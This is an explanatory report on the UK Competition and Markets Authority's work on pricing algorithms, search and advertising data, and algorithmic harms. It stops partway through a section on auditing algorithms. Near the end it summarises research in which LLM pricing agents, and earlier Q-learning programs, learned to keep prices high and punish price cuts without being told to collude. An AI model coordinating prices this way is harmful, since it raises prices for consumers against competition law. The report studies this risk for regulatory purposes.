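# The UK Competition and Markets Authority's work on algorithms and AI before 2023

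## The CMA, its sponsor department and its first studies of pricing algorithms

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the United Kingdom's principal competition and consumer protection regulator. It took over from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) and the Competition Commission in April 2014. In 2018 it published a study of the software that firms use to set prices. In January 2021 it published a broader paper on the harms of algorithms, and in 2023 it reviewed foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

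The CMA can investigate and fine firms that break competition law, for instance by running a cartel. It also enforces consumer protection law, though until April 2025 it had to go to court if a trader would not change its conduct. It examines mergers that could substantially lessen competition, and it can open a market study, an inquiry into how a whole market works. A market investigation goes deeper and can end in binding orders. In its response to the government's *Modernising consumer markets green paper* (2018), the CMA cited retail banking, where it had required banks to let customers share their account data securely with other providers.

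Some terms recur in the CMA's work on algorithms. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021) uses "algorithmic system" broadly to mean an algorithm together with its data, models and objectives and the people who run and use it. A theory of harm is a regulator's explanation of how a practice could damage competition or consumers, which the regulator then tests against evidence. Choice architecture is the way a firm presents options to people, including the order, defaults, prompts and wording. Ex-ante rules bind a firm before anyone has shown that it caused harm.

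### What sponsorship by BEIS meant

Until February 2023 the CMA's sponsor department was the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). A sponsor department is the ministry that answers for a public body in government and sets its legal framework, but does not direct its individual cases. The CMA is a non-ministerial department, so its own board runs it and it accounts directly to Parliament. Under the CMA and BEIS's *Framework Agreement* (2021), its funding came directly from the Treasury. Its chief executive answered to Parliament for the spending. For most bodies attached to BEIS, the department's own top official was ultimately responsible for the money they spent, according to a statement on the department's accounts (BEIS, 2022).

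BEIS influenced the CMA through appointments and policy. The Business Secretary appointed the chair, the board members, the chief executive and the panel members who decide in-depth merger and market inquiries independently of the board. BEIS also wrote the strategic steer, which set out the government's priorities for competition and consumer policy. The steer does not bind the CMA, according to a later recruitment notice for panel members, and the CMA could comment on it in draft. In 2018 the CMA asked ministers to add an explicit reference to consumer law enforcement. Ministers could intervene in the CMA's decisions only where statute allowed, as with mergers that raise public interest questions.

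None of this made BEIS the client for the CMA's research. The CMA undertook its papers on algorithms on its own account.

When the government broke up BEIS in February 2023, sponsorship passed to the new Department for Business and Trade. The Treasury still funds the CMA, and the Secretary of State still makes the appointments. The 2021 agreement remained the formal text until July 2026, when the CMA and Department for Business and Trade's *Framework document* (2026) replaced it. The new text gives the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology a role in the governance of digital markets regulation, and makes economic growth and household prosperity the "clear end goal" of the CMA's stated purpose.

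### How pricing algorithms can support collusion

A pricing algorithm takes prices as an input, produces a price as its output, or does both. Many are very simple, such as the function Amazon offers sellers to match the lowest competing price. But simple rules can interact in ways nobody planned. In 2011, two Amazon sellers of a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, were using pricing software. The first seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the second seller's, and the second seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price reached $23 million before one of the sellers noticed.

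Competition authorities worry about a less visible outcome, in which prices stay above the competitive level. Such prices have always been hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them £6 a unit. Both charge £10 and split 100 buyers a week, so each earns 50 times £4, or £200. If one cuts its price to £9 and its rival is slow to react, the price-cutter wins all 100 buyers and earns £300. If the rival's software matches the cut at once, the two still split the buyers and the price-cutter earns only £150.

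Whether undercutting is profitable depends on how long it goes undetected. Each undetected week earns a seller an extra £100, and each week at the matched price costs it £50, compared with leaving the price alone. A seller undetected for two weeks gains £200, which it loses after four weeks at the matched price. A seller undetected for one hour gains about 60p. As the CMA's *Pricing algorithms* (2018) put it, if punishment is immediate then "there is no benefit to deviation", however little a firm cares about its future profits.

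Software can therefore help to police an explicit agreement, as it did in the CMA's case on Trod and GB eye, which both sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK website. The two firms agreed not to undercut each other on certain products, and each used repricing software to monitor and adjust its prices accordingly. They stayed in touch to check that the arrangement was working and to sort out problems with the software. In its note for the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017), the UK reported that the CMA had fined Trod over £160,000, after a 20 per cent discount for its admission and cooperation. Trod's managing director was also disqualified from acting as a company director for five years. GB eye, which had reported the cartel, was not fined. The case was legally conventional, because people had made the agreement and the software only carried it out.

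A harder case arises when competitors hand their pricing to the same outside firm without ever speaking to each other, which competition lawyers call hub-and-spoke. The risk is greater if the firm serves more of the market, draws on confidential data from several clients, or uses software that sets prices to maximise the clients' joint profit, perhaps because its fee is a percentage of all their sales.

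Finally, algorithms might learn to coordinate by themselves. A seller could instruct a learning algorithm to maximise profit, and by trial and error it might learn that price cuts provoke retaliation and high prices do not. If rivals' algorithms learned the same thing, the result would be tacit collusion, in which prices are above the competitive level without any agreement or communication between the firms. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke also describe an intermediate case, the "predictable agent", in which people deliberately write rules that follow a price leader and punish price cuts. The CMA thought it would be difficult to bring self-taught coordination within the European Union's ban on anti-competitive agreements.

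### The working paper of October 2018

*Pricing algorithms* was an economic study and did not include legal analysis. The CMA's economists reviewed the literature, spoke to other competition authorities, contacted a small number of software suppliers and ran some tests of their own.

The supplier evidence came from two firms, both serving sellers on Amazon. One sold off-the-shelf software built on fairly simple rules. The other managed prices for its clients and claimed to use machine learning, with data on past sales, rivals' prices and rivals' stock levels. Simple repricing tools often just charge the lowest price, whereas this second kind of software weighs a higher margin against lost sales. The firms also described how raising prices at quiet times of day may reduce competitive pressure. This is suggestive, because a seller can use quiet hours to test its rivals' reactions at little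 cost, but two interviews are too few to show how common the practice was. The CMA relied on an academic study for evidence of the wider use of such software. The study covered 1,641 best-selling Amazon products and identified about 500 sellers as probable users.

Most of the evidence on learning algorithms came from simulations. Quite simple algorithms had reached collusive prices in artificial markets, but a little noise in the price information, or a small change in costs or demand, could end the collusion. More complex algorithms often failed to cooperate at all. In one model by the economist David Foster, firms colluded tacitly when all of them used the same trial-and-error method, but not when only one large firm used it.

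The CMA's main objection to these studies was that they took each firm's choice of algorithm as given. A real seller that sees its rivals keeping prices high can switch to more aggressive software. In a theoretical model by Bruno Salcedo, firms can revise their algorithms, and their profits still end up close to a monopolist's. But Salcedo assumed that firms can read each other's algorithms, including how these would respond to events that have not yet happened. The CMA doubted that this would be true in real markets, and noted that reading a rival's code could amount to communication between the firms.

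Its conclusions were therefore tentative. It identified the shared supplier as the most immediate risk, because firms need only adopt the same pricing model. It concluded that algorithms could be the "last piece of the puzzle" in markets already prone to coordination, such as those with few sellers and near-identical products. It found sustained collusion "less likely than not" in markets with many competitors, very different products and easy entry. Walker (2018), in a CMA presentation the same month, said that concerns about tacit collusion could be neither assumed nor dismissed, and that ignoring the issue was definitely a bad response. Later experiments strengthened the case for concern, and the CMA discussed them in its 2021 paper.

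The working paper also suggested that an authority could in principle audit a pricing algorithm's objective, since someone has to set one for even the most sophisticated algorithm. An algorithm that maximises profit on each single sale has less reason to give up money now for higher prices later. However, the CMA did not consider this a reliable test for collusion, because some very short-sighted algorithms had also produced collusive prices in simulations. It listed auditing algorithms among the topics for further research, and in autumn 2018 it was still recruiting data scientists for a new data unit.

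### Looking for personalised prices

The CMA's own tests concerned a different practice, personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices according to what the seller infers they will pay. In October 2017 CMA staff ran what amounted to a small mystery shopping exercise on ten websites: Opodo, Booking.com, Ryanair, Expedia, Amazon, Staples, Asda, Tesco, Apple and Zara. For three products on each site, they compared a Windows computer with a Mac, a logged-in customer with an anonymous one, and a direct visit with one through a comparison or cashback site. They made at least 90 checks in all. They viewed each product on two computers at the same moment, so that ordinary price changes over the day would not look like personalisation.

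The testers found no personalised prices apart from discounts that Expedia openly advertised to members. A car hire booking on Opodo once appeared to cost £11 more through a cashback site, but they could not reproduce the difference. The search results did vary. On Opodo, the first three hotels listed cost £720, £220 and £300 for the anonymous visitor and £570, £1,500 and £680 for the logged-in one, although a search for another destination showed no such pattern.

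The CMA found no personalised prices in this exercise, but that is weak evidence that UK retailers were not using them. The CMA did not test purchase history, which is perhaps the most obvious basis for guessing what a customer will pay, and it changed only one factor at a time. The sample was also small. An American study that the CMA cited had found price differences for between 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of products on a few sites. If UK retailers had been personalising 2 per cent of their prices, a sample of 30 products would have had a slightly better than even chance of missing it. In its note for the OECD's *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018), the UK acknowledged the limits of the exercise and also cited a larger European Commission study. That study found price differences in only 6 per cent of tests, with a median difference below 1.6 per cent. But 61 per cent of the 160 websites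 in it personalised the ranking of offers, which fits what the CMA had seen.

The CMA also asked whether personalised pricing and collusion could occur together. It thought tacit collusion very unlikely where prices are truly personal, because a rival could send secret discounts by email and a firm cannot punish a price cut it cannot see.

In November 2018 the government announced research into personalised pricing. The government commissioned the work and the CMA supported it, according to Credit Connect's *Government and CMA to research consumer personalised pricing targeting* (2018). The research would examine how common the practice was, how businesses applied it through search engines, apps and comparison tools, and how far it kept shoppers from the best deals. It would also examine the use of personal details such as address, marital status and travel history.

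It is not entirely clear what came of this. The most likely product is *Personalised pricing and disclosure*, a review that the government published in July 2021, although its published summary does not mention the 2018 announcement. The review deals with a narrower question, whether it helps consumers when firms have to disclose that they personalise prices. It draws on existing studies and economic reasoning, so it did not provide the promised measurement of how common personalised pricing was. Six months before the review was published, the CMA still described the evidence on online retailers as limited.

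### The Digital Markets Unit

Enforcement against individual firms is slow and usually begins after the conduct has occurred. A taskforce led by the CMA recommended ex-ante rules, which are set in advance, for the most powerful digital firms instead. In its November 2020 response to the CMA's market study of online platforms and digital advertising, the government decided to create a Digital Markets Unit (DMU) inside the CMA to run such a regime.

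The DMU opened in April 2021 without statutory powers. The framework agreement of that August tasked it with preparing for the new regime. In the meantime, the CMA had to use its existing tools for any action against a digital firm. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provided the new powers, which took effect in January 2025. The CMA can now designate a firm as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity if the firm holds substantial and entrenched market power there. It can then set rules for that firm's conduct, order changes to open up competition, and impose fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches.

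Under the same Act, the CMA can now decide for itself whether a trader has broken consumer law, without going to court. Business Companion's *CMA launches consumer protection drive on online pricing practices* reported that the CMA opened its first cases under this power as part of a drive on online pricing. It did so after a review raised concerns about misleading countdown timers and charges that sellers add late in a purchase.

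## The data unit and its work on cases, 2018 to 2022

The CMA announced in November 2017, almost a year before it published *Pricing algorithms*, that it would set up a team of data scientists. It already used data in its cases, but it wanted a central team that could "match the increasing levels of expertise in companies" (The Register, *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team*, 2017). In May 2018 it appointed Stefan Hunt, an economist who had founded a similar unit at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. The CMA (2018) expected him to manage about ten people.

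The Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit launched in February 2019 and soon outgrew that plan. The CMA had recruited 15 data scientists by May 2019, and the team had 20 data scientists and engineers by October, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (2019). By June 2022 the unit had almost 50 staff. That figure slightly overstates the growth because it includes specialists in digital forensics and electronic documents, skills the CMA had before the unit existed.

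Hunt (2022) described the unit's work in detail in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*. He had founded the unit and still led it, but wrote in a personal capacity. Readers can check his claims about search and advertising data, because the CMA published its methods and, for the search data, Google's objections. Much of the rest depends on his word, including his statement that technologists in meetings sometimes immediately caught firms being "technically misleading".

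### How the unit worked

Hunt reported to the CMA's Chief Economist. Economists had usually led the CMA's data analysis before the unit existed, and in 2022 about 100 of them worked on cases, compared with about 25 people from DaTA. Hunt thought the arrangement worked well because the economists were already part of case teams and could help the unit find the cases that best suited its skills.

At first the unit relied on data scientists, who extract findings from data, and data engineers, who build the systems that store and process it. Hunt had assumed that they would also want to join case teams and work out, for instance, how companies track people online, but most preferred to write code. The unit therefore created a technology insight team and began recruiting for it in October 2019. Its members study companies' technical documents, speak to the engineers who built the systems, and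 explain what they learn to lawyers and economists. Some came from law, economics or technology policy.

Hunt divided the unit's work into five roles: advising case teams on technology, acquiring and analysing data, building software tools, applying behavioural science, and researching new technologies and possible cases. He thought advice achieved the most per person, because one or two specialists could change the direction of a case. When Facebook's owner, Meta, bought Giphy, which supplied animated images to many apps, one of the unit's data scientists examined what Meta could learn from Giphy's data. The CMA concluded that Meta might be able to follow usage trends on competing apps in real time, though with some imprecision.

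One of the more routine tools was a portal through which merging firms submit their documents. It checks the format automatically, and it let case teams start reading after one day instead of four. The CMA had to take in more than seven million documents for Nvidia's proposed purchase of the chip designer ARM, while its earlier systems could handle only a few hundred thousand.

### Comparing Google's and Bing's search data

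One of the unit's first large projects was for the CMA's market study of online platforms and digital advertising, which ran from July 2019 to July 2020. The CMA used its legal powers to obtain data on every UK search on Google and Bing in one week of 2020. Search text can contain private details such as home addresses, so the CMA received it only in hashed form. Hashing turns text into an unreadable code, and identical text always produces the same code, so the CMA could match queries across the two search engines without knowing what anyone had typed.

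Almost all of the most common queries appeared in both sets of data. Rare queries, which the CMA defined as those a search engine received only once or twice in the week, overlapped much less, and they made up between 30 and 40 per cent of searches on each engine. According to the CMA's *Appendix I*, only about 1 per cent of Google's rare searches were for queries that Bing also received, whereas 31 per cent of Bing's rare searches were for queries that Google also received. Hunt gives the lower figure as 0.95 per cent. His statement that Google had "over 30 times better data" on rare queries comes from dividing the larger percentage by the smaller.

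Much of this ratio reflects Google's size, so it does not mean that Google's results were 30 times better. Suppose Google receives 1,600 different queries and Bing receives 100, and 34 of these appear in both sets. The shared queries are 34 per cent of Bing's total but only about 2 per cent of Google's. The first percentage is 16 times the second, exactly the ratio of the two totals. The CMA's figures for all distinct queries, common and rare, were almost identical to these. The ratio for rare queries does not depend only on the totals, because the CMA compared each firm's rare queries with all of the other firm's queries, but size still affects it a great deal. The overlap would also have been larger if the CMA had received the queries after spelling correction, since a misspelt query counts as a different one.

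The gap matters because search engines use earlier users' clicks to improve their results. One more search helps little if thousands of people have already typed the same query, but it helps more if the query is rare, and Google receives any given rare query more often than Bing does. The CMA concluded that Google's scale helped it return more relevant results, particularly for rare queries, and limited other search engines' ability to compete. Hunt wrote that the analysis led the case team to consider making Google share its query and click data.

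Google disputed the importance of scale. It argued that Bing's results had not improved after a 2010 deal with Yahoo doubled the number of queries Bing received, and that its own BERT language technology had not depended on large-scale access to uncommon queries. The CMA replied that Bing was still far smaller than Google after the deal, and that a large number of searches could still help a firm test and refine new technology.

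The matching exercise measured only the gap in data. To assess how that gap affected the quality of search results, the CMA relied on academic research and on what the search companies told it. The direct comparisons of quality were mixed. In Microsoft's own tests in late 2019, users preferred Google's results to Bing's by 42 per cent to 23 when they could see the brands, but only by 37 per cent to 35 when they could not. Google's tests showed a clearer lead. None of these tests separated rare queries from common ones, so they could not establish the effect of the data gap on quality.

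The CMA also used the search data to compare advertising prices. *Opening the Black Box* (Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020), a summary of the market study's data work by CMA staff, reported that a click on the top text advert cost 30 to 40 per cent more on Google than on Bing for the same queries and type of device. A separate analysis of several billion bids in advertising auctions, however, found that Google's charges were broadly in line with estimates for the wider market. Google took about 30 per cent of what advertisers spent when they used its services to place adverts on other companies' websites.

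Google's share of search has barely changed since. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* reports that Google still handled more than 90 per cent of UK queries when the CMA designated it as having strategic market status in October 2025. The investigation reused some data that search companies had supplied for the earlier market study. In January 2026 the CMA began consulting on conduct rules for Google's search business.

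### What cookies are worth to publishers

A third-party cookie is a small file that a company other than the website's owner places in a visitor's browser. It lets advertisers recognise the same person on different websites and bid more for people who seem likely to buy. In 2019 Google ran a trial to find out what publishers would earn without these cookies. It assigned users at random to two groups and stopped its advertising systems from using the cookie information for one of them. At the CMA's request, Google kept the UK data and ran the trial for longer.

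A simple comparison showed that publishers earned 42 per cent less per advert when Google blocked the cookies. But pages in the blocked group also carried fewer adverts, so revenue per advert understated the loss. After restricting the sample to users with cookies and making other adjustments, the CMA estimated a fall of 52 per cent per page visit. Some visits were missing from the data, apparently because nobody had bought an advert. To allow for them, the CMA added enough visits with zero revenue to make the two groups equal in size, which raised the estimated fall to 70 per cent.

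The last step assumes that no other company sold adverts for the missing visits. Some may have, and Google's data would not have included those sales. The CMA's *Appendix F Consumer control over data collection* therefore describes 70 per cent as probably an upper bound on the short-run loss. The trial also could not show what would happen if cookies disappeared everywhere, because advertisers would then adapt, for example by matching adverts to the content of the page. An earlier academic study found that cookies raised publishers' revenue by only 4 per cent, but it did not assign users at random.

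Hunt's main text mistakenly describes the result as a "roughly 70%" increase in the price of advertising due to targeting. His more detailed box correctly gives it as a 70 per cent fall in publishers' revenue. If revenue falls by 70 per cent, from £100 to £30, it has to rise by 233 per cent to return to £100. Revenue per page also depends on how many adverts the page carries, not just on their price. The CMA's estimates of the fall in revenue per advert ranged from 36 to 58 per cent.

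Google excluded some users from the trial who were logged in to their Google accounts. Its systems could obtain equivalent information from those accounts, so blocking cookies would have had little effect for these users. This illustrates the competition problem, because without cookies Google would still know a great deal about many of the people it showed adverts to, while most publishers would not.

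### The Privacy Sandbox case

In early 2020 Google announced that it would remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. It proposed to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox. One tool would infer a user's interests from their browsing history, so that advertisers could target those interests with little risk of identifying the person. Another would show advertisers how many people bought something after seeing an advert, but would combine the results, delay them and add random noise to hide individual purchases.

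The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021, before Google had made the change, and worked closely with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The CMA was concerned that Google would favour its own advertising business and that rivals would lose access to information Google kept. Three members of the DaTA unit joined the case team. Hunt accepted that an economist or lawyer could have understood the technology, but thought specialists understood it faster and more thoroughly.

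In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google and closed the investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law. Google agreed not to design the new tools to favour its own services and to limit the data its advertising business could use. It also had to pause before removing the cookies so that the CMA could decide whether to reopen the case.

Google eventually kept the cookies. In July 2024 it proposed to let users choose whether to keep them, and in April 2025 it dropped its plan for a separate prompt offering that choice. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, the CMA proposed in June 2025 to release Google from its commitments because they no longer seemed necessary. The commitments still applied at the end of July, while the CMA considered responses to its consultation.

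The CMA also published the results of tests that Google and other companies ran on the new tools. Publishers' revenue fell by about 30 per cent even with the tools switched on, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*. Revenue fell by 70 per cent in the earlier trial, but the methods differed, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much revenue the tools saved.

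### Fake reviews and Covid complaints

By 2022 the unit's longest project was on fake online reviews. The CMA began with eBay and Facebook, where people were buying and selling reviews, and DaTA staff helped assess the companies' plans to detect and stop the trade. The unit then used automated software to collect reviews from several websites and looked for suspicious patterns. This helped the CMA choose which companies to investigate and gave staff some experience of the methods those companies might use themselves.

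The CMA then investigated how Google and Amazon identified and dealt with fake reviews. DaTA staff wrote large parts of the formal requests for data and for details of the companies' algorithms. These requests gave the CMA an advantage over the 2017 tests for personalised prices, in which its staff could only observe websites from the outside.

In March 2020 the CMA set up a web form for complaints about problems linked to the Covid pandemic, such as sharp price rises and cancelled holidays. It received more than 5,000 complaints a week for several weeks, and over 15,000 in the busiest. People could describe their problems in their own words, which made the complaints hard to sort by hand. The unit wrote software to identify the products involved, and trained a machine learning model on complaints that people had already labelled to sort new ones by industry.

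CMA staff received reports on the main problems at least once a week. Hunt said the system led to several consumer law cases and showed that complaints fell significantly after the CMA intervened. He did not say how often the software misclassified complaints. The fall is weak evidence that the interventions worked, because complaints could have dropped anyway as the first shock of lockdown passed.

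### Online choice architecture

In early 2020 the CMA set up the Behavioural Hub, a team of behavioural scientists that grew from three people to six. For the digital advertising study, the team examined how platforms asked users for permission to use their data, and found long, complex privacy policies and default settings that favoured the platforms. It also worked on automatically renewing subscriptions for antivirus software and video games, studying the companies' emails, websites and notifications in detail.

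In April 2022 the Hub published two papers on choice architecture on websites and apps. The shorter paper set out 21 practices that could harm consumers or competition, and the longer one reviewed the evidence for each. Like the unit's January 2021 paper on algorithms, they were meant to prepare the CMA for future cases. Whether one of the 21 practices does harm can depend on the setting. A default, for example, can save people a tedious decision or steer them towards the option most profitable for the seller. The CMA therefore still had to find out how common the harmful uses were, and it promised further research on this in different sectors.

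The Hub had mostly relied on published research and evidence from companies, but in June 2022 it was finishing its first experiment, which tested whether misleading environmental claims affected what people searched for and bought. The participants made hypothetical choices online, so the results might not match what people do when they spend their own money.

### What held the unit back

Bill Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, praised units like DaTA, calling the arrival of technologists "one of the top five developments in competition" in three decades. But he was speaking about competition agencies in general, and had until recently been a non-executive director of the CMA. Critics concentrated on the market study. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected to the CMA's "selective focus on two companies", a complaint about the study's scope more than the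 quality of the data work.

Hunt said hiring was easier than he had expected, especially for junior staff, who liked the idea of regulating big technology companies in the public interest. It was much harder to find technically skilled people who also wanted to do qualitative work and could quickly learn competition law and economics, and harder still to find managers with that combination.

The unit worked on almost all of the CMA's digital cases but spent more than a small amount of time on only two or three. Many of its staff were new to competition work, which limited their influence on how case teams planned their analysis at the start.

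Building software also conflicted with casework, because a useful tool can take a long time to develop and needs regular feedback from its users, while the CMA's lawyers and economists had immediate deadlines on their cases. Hunt thought the unit should have set itself more demanding targets and shown colleagues rough versions much earlier. He still wanted it to build more, particularly tools for routinely monitoring public websites, which he hoped would let the CMA find problems itself instead of waiting for complaints.

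The unit was still expanding in the spring of 2023. Its technology insight team was recruiting six more people, partly because the CMA expected Parliament to give the Digital Markets Unit new powers. The team's recent work included investigations of mobile browsers, cloud gaming and Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision.

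## The January 2021 paper on algorithms and harm

The DaTA unit had 35 people when it published *Algorithms* on 19 January 2021. The paper is a literature review of academic studies, press reports and past cases, and it considers how a regulator could investigate the harms they describe. The CMA launched its Analysing Algorithms programme with the paper, and promised to identify problem markets and firms, take cases where necessary, and work with other regulators and industry on standards and audits. It asked for evidence by 16 March.

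The CMA chose not to work out which UK laws could deal with each harm, or to cover harms to people as citizens, such as effects on elections. It said it would look first at algorithms used by a powerful firm or most of an industry, which can do more damage because one fault reaches a great many people, and at algorithms that inform decisions about jobs, credit or housing, where the stakes are higher.

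### Prices, rankings and discrimination

The CMA still had little evidence that online retailers openly showed different prices to different people. It suggested that firms might personalise prices less visibly to protect their reputations, for instance through vouchers and renewal offers. The clearest example came from insurance, where the Financial Conduct Authority had found that some home and motor insurers identified the customers most likely to renew, then raised their prices every year. This affected older people more, and over time the increases could reach 100 per cent or more. At 10 per cent a year, a £300 premium would rise to £643 by the eighth renewal.

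Personalised pricing can also help consumers. A company may offer a discount to someone who would not pay its standard price, and a new company can use targeted offers to win customers from an established one. In theory, the established company can also drive the newcomer out by cutting prices only for the customers most likely to leave.

Personalised ranking is much more common than personalised pricing. In 2018, the European Commission found it on 61 per cent of 160 shopping sites. A shop that shows expensive products first to people who seem willing to pay more can achieve much the same result as personalised pricing without changing any prices. But the 61 per cent includes every site that personalised the order of its results, not just those that steered people towards more expensive products, and some of the reordering probably helped people find what they wanted.

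Personalisation can also discriminate without anyone intending it. ProPublica, an American news organisation, found that the price of an online exam preparation course depended on where customers lived. Asians were almost twice as likely as other people to live in areas where the course cost more. Another study examined gender-neutral adverts for careers in science and engineering. It costs more to show adverts to women because more advertisers compete to reach them, so a system that buys as many views as it can within a fixed budget will show such an advert to more men than women. UK equality law can cover unintended effects like these, but outsiders rarely have enough data to prove them.

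### Platforms that favour themselves or their partners

The CMA had already investigated rankings on hotel booking sites in a case it opened in October 2017. It found that the commission a hotel paid affected its position on some sites, which did not make this clear. People tend to choose options near the top of a list, so a hotel could get more bookings by paying more commission, while customers thought they were seeing the best offers. Messages about how many other people were viewing a hotel could also mislead, because they sometimes counted people looking at different dates. By February 2019 the companies had promised to be open about these practices.

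In 2019 an online travel agency alleged that its competitors Booking.com and Expedia demoted hotels in their rankings as punishment for offering cheaper rooms on rival booking sites. The CMA noted that academic research was consistent with the allegation. La Tribune de l'Hôtellerie's *Bruxelles ouvre une enquête contre Booking.com sur les commissions* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 21 October 2026 over matters including paid rankings and commissions.

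Self-preferencing occurs when a platform favours its own products or services over those of rivals that depend on it. The CMA's main example was the European Commission's 2017 decision on Google Shopping, Google's price comparison service. Google used algorithms to push poor-quality sites down its search results, which also demoted competing comparison services. Google exempted its own service from these algorithms and displayed it prominently. The Commission objected to this unequal treatment, not simply to the use of an algorithm that demoted some sites.

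A platform can also damage other businesses by accident. When Facebook changed its News Feed in 2016 to show more posts from friends and family, some publishers lost up to 25 per cent of their traffic. The CMA thought businesses should receive notice and an explanation of changes that could affect them significantly.

Finally, the CMA was concerned about platforms that say they use algorithms to prevent harm but do not let anyone check how well the algorithms work. Amazon used machine learning to remove fake reviews, yet the consumer group Which? found thousands of fake or suspicious reviews on Amazon's site. A platform has some reason to remove fake reviews, since customers may stop trusting it. But if people must buy a product before reviewing it, the platform also earns money from purchases made in order to post fake reviews.

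### Why the CMA became more concerned about collusion

In 2018 the CMA thought pricing algorithms could possibly learn to collude on their own, but it found that the simulation results were not robust. By 2021 it called collusion "an increasingly significant risk" if firms widely adopted more complex pricing algorithms. The strongest new evidence came from two studies.

The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues ran a simulated market in which sellers set prices by Q-learning, a fairly simple form of trial-and-error learning. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another. It then updates the estimate for the price it charged, using the profit it just made plus the future profit it expects from the new situation. It can therefore learn that a price cut raises profit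 now but lowers it later.

In the earlier example, two sellers each earn £200 a week at a price of £10. A seller that cuts its price earns £300 a week until its rival matches the cut, and £150 a week afterwards. If the rival takes a week to respond, and the seller values each week's profit at 90 per cent of the previous week's, cutting the price is worth £1,650 in total, while keeping it at £10 is worth £2,000. A program that has tried both often enough can learn to keep the price high.

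Calvano's programs learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts without being told to, but only after many rounds of experimentation in a stable market. The study also did not resolve the CMA's main objection from 2018, because its sellers could not switch to a more aggressive program when they saw a rival keeping prices high. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) nevertheless credits the study with making algorithmic collusion a subject of heated discussion.

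The other study, by Stephanie Assad and three colleagues, examined real prices at German petrol stations. They inferred when a station had adopted a pricing algorithm from abrupt changes in its pricing behaviour. They estimated that margins rose by about 9 per cent after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had raised margins just by setting better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. The rise also began only about a year after algorithms had spread through the market, which suggested to the CMA that the algorithms had gradually learned to coordinate.

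The 9 per cent rise was in the margin, not the pump price, so a margin of 8 cents a litre, for example, would rise to about 8.7 cents. The researchers could not see how the software made its decisions, so they had to infer collusion from its effects. The CMA knew of no earlier study of this kind in a real market. The number of firms using pricing algorithms was also uncertain. Estimates ranged from 8 per cent of firms in a Portuguese survey to 28 per cent of respondents in a European Commission inquiry.

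### The evidence and the CMA's position in 2026

Researchers have since turned to large language models, which a business can instruct in ordinary language to set its prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer on whether such models set high prices in repeated markets when nobody has told them to collude. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) reports that they did, and that the wording of their instructions affected the outcome. An apparently harmless instruction might therefore make collusion more likely. The CMA suggests that businesses test different prompts and explicitly instruct the model not to collude.

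However, most of these experiments use identical or very similar models. Keppo and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), varied how patient the models were and what they knew about rivals' past prices. High prices were harder to sustain when one model was less patient than the other, because the less patient model can gain more by cutting its price. In the example above, if the price-cutter values each week's profit at half the previous week's, cutting the price is worth £450 and leaving it alone £400. The CMA also infers from this study that having more models, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk.

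The CMA still says the field has no overall consensus, and it cited only two empirical studies of real markets, one of them Assad's. Its legal position has become firmer on firms that coordinate only through a shared supplier. In 2021 it was unclear whether competition authorities could object to this. The CMA now tells businesses that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a supplier's price recommendations to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody has told them this.

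Collusion that algorithms learn on their own remains harder to prosecute, because the ban on anti-competitive agreements applies only where there is some form of agreement or concerted practice. The CMA may be able to address such coordination through a market investigation, which does not require proof that the firms reached an understanding. It also screens markets for algorithmic collusion and offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

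In a current case, opened on 24 February 2026, the CMA is investigating the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott, along with CoStar, whose analytics tool STR the chains used. The CMA suspects that the chains shared sensitive information through the tool, which could help each predict what the others would do. When it opened the case, it had not decided whether there was enough evidence of an infringement to bring formal allegations. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) scheduled initial information gathering until August.

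### Auditing an algorithm from outside

In the 2021 paper the CMA also reviewed ways to audit algorithms, beginning with methods that need no help from the firm. One is mystery shopping, in which investigators compare what a site shows to different customers, as the CMA did in 2017. They have to allow for random variation, because a site may show different results even to identical visitors. They also cannot see all the data the site holds on a customer or which category it has put the customer in, so they may never test the factor that determines what the customer sees.

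Scraping uses software to collect web pages automatically, which allows much larger samples. Researchers used it to gather workers' profiles, reviews and search positions from two freelance marketplaces, TaskRabbit and Fiverr. They compared workers with similar attributes and found gender and racial bias in TaskRabbit's rankings, but not in Fiverr's. They could not determine the cause this way, since TaskRabbit's algorithm might have been responding to biased behaviour by customers. The CMA supported the responsible use of scraping for audits, although it is not always feasible and some sites prohibit it.

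Investigators can also create simulated users. They give each one an artificial browsing history, change a characteristic such as age or gender, and compare the adverts or prices each user is shown. This is quicker than recruiting people, but an algorithm may react differently to a real person's messier history. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation recommended a project by the news organisation The Markup, which paid a panel of real users to share data from their social media accounts.

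None of these methods is well suited to proving algorithmic collusion. An investigator may be able to show that prices in a market are too high, but it is much harder to work out from outside what each algorithm contributed.

### Auditing with the firm's data and code

The CMA recommended that investigators with access to a firm start with its documents. These can show what the developers wanted the algorithm to maximise, how they measured success and what problems they had already found. But documents mainly record what people intended or noticed, and a complex system can do things its developers did not foresee.

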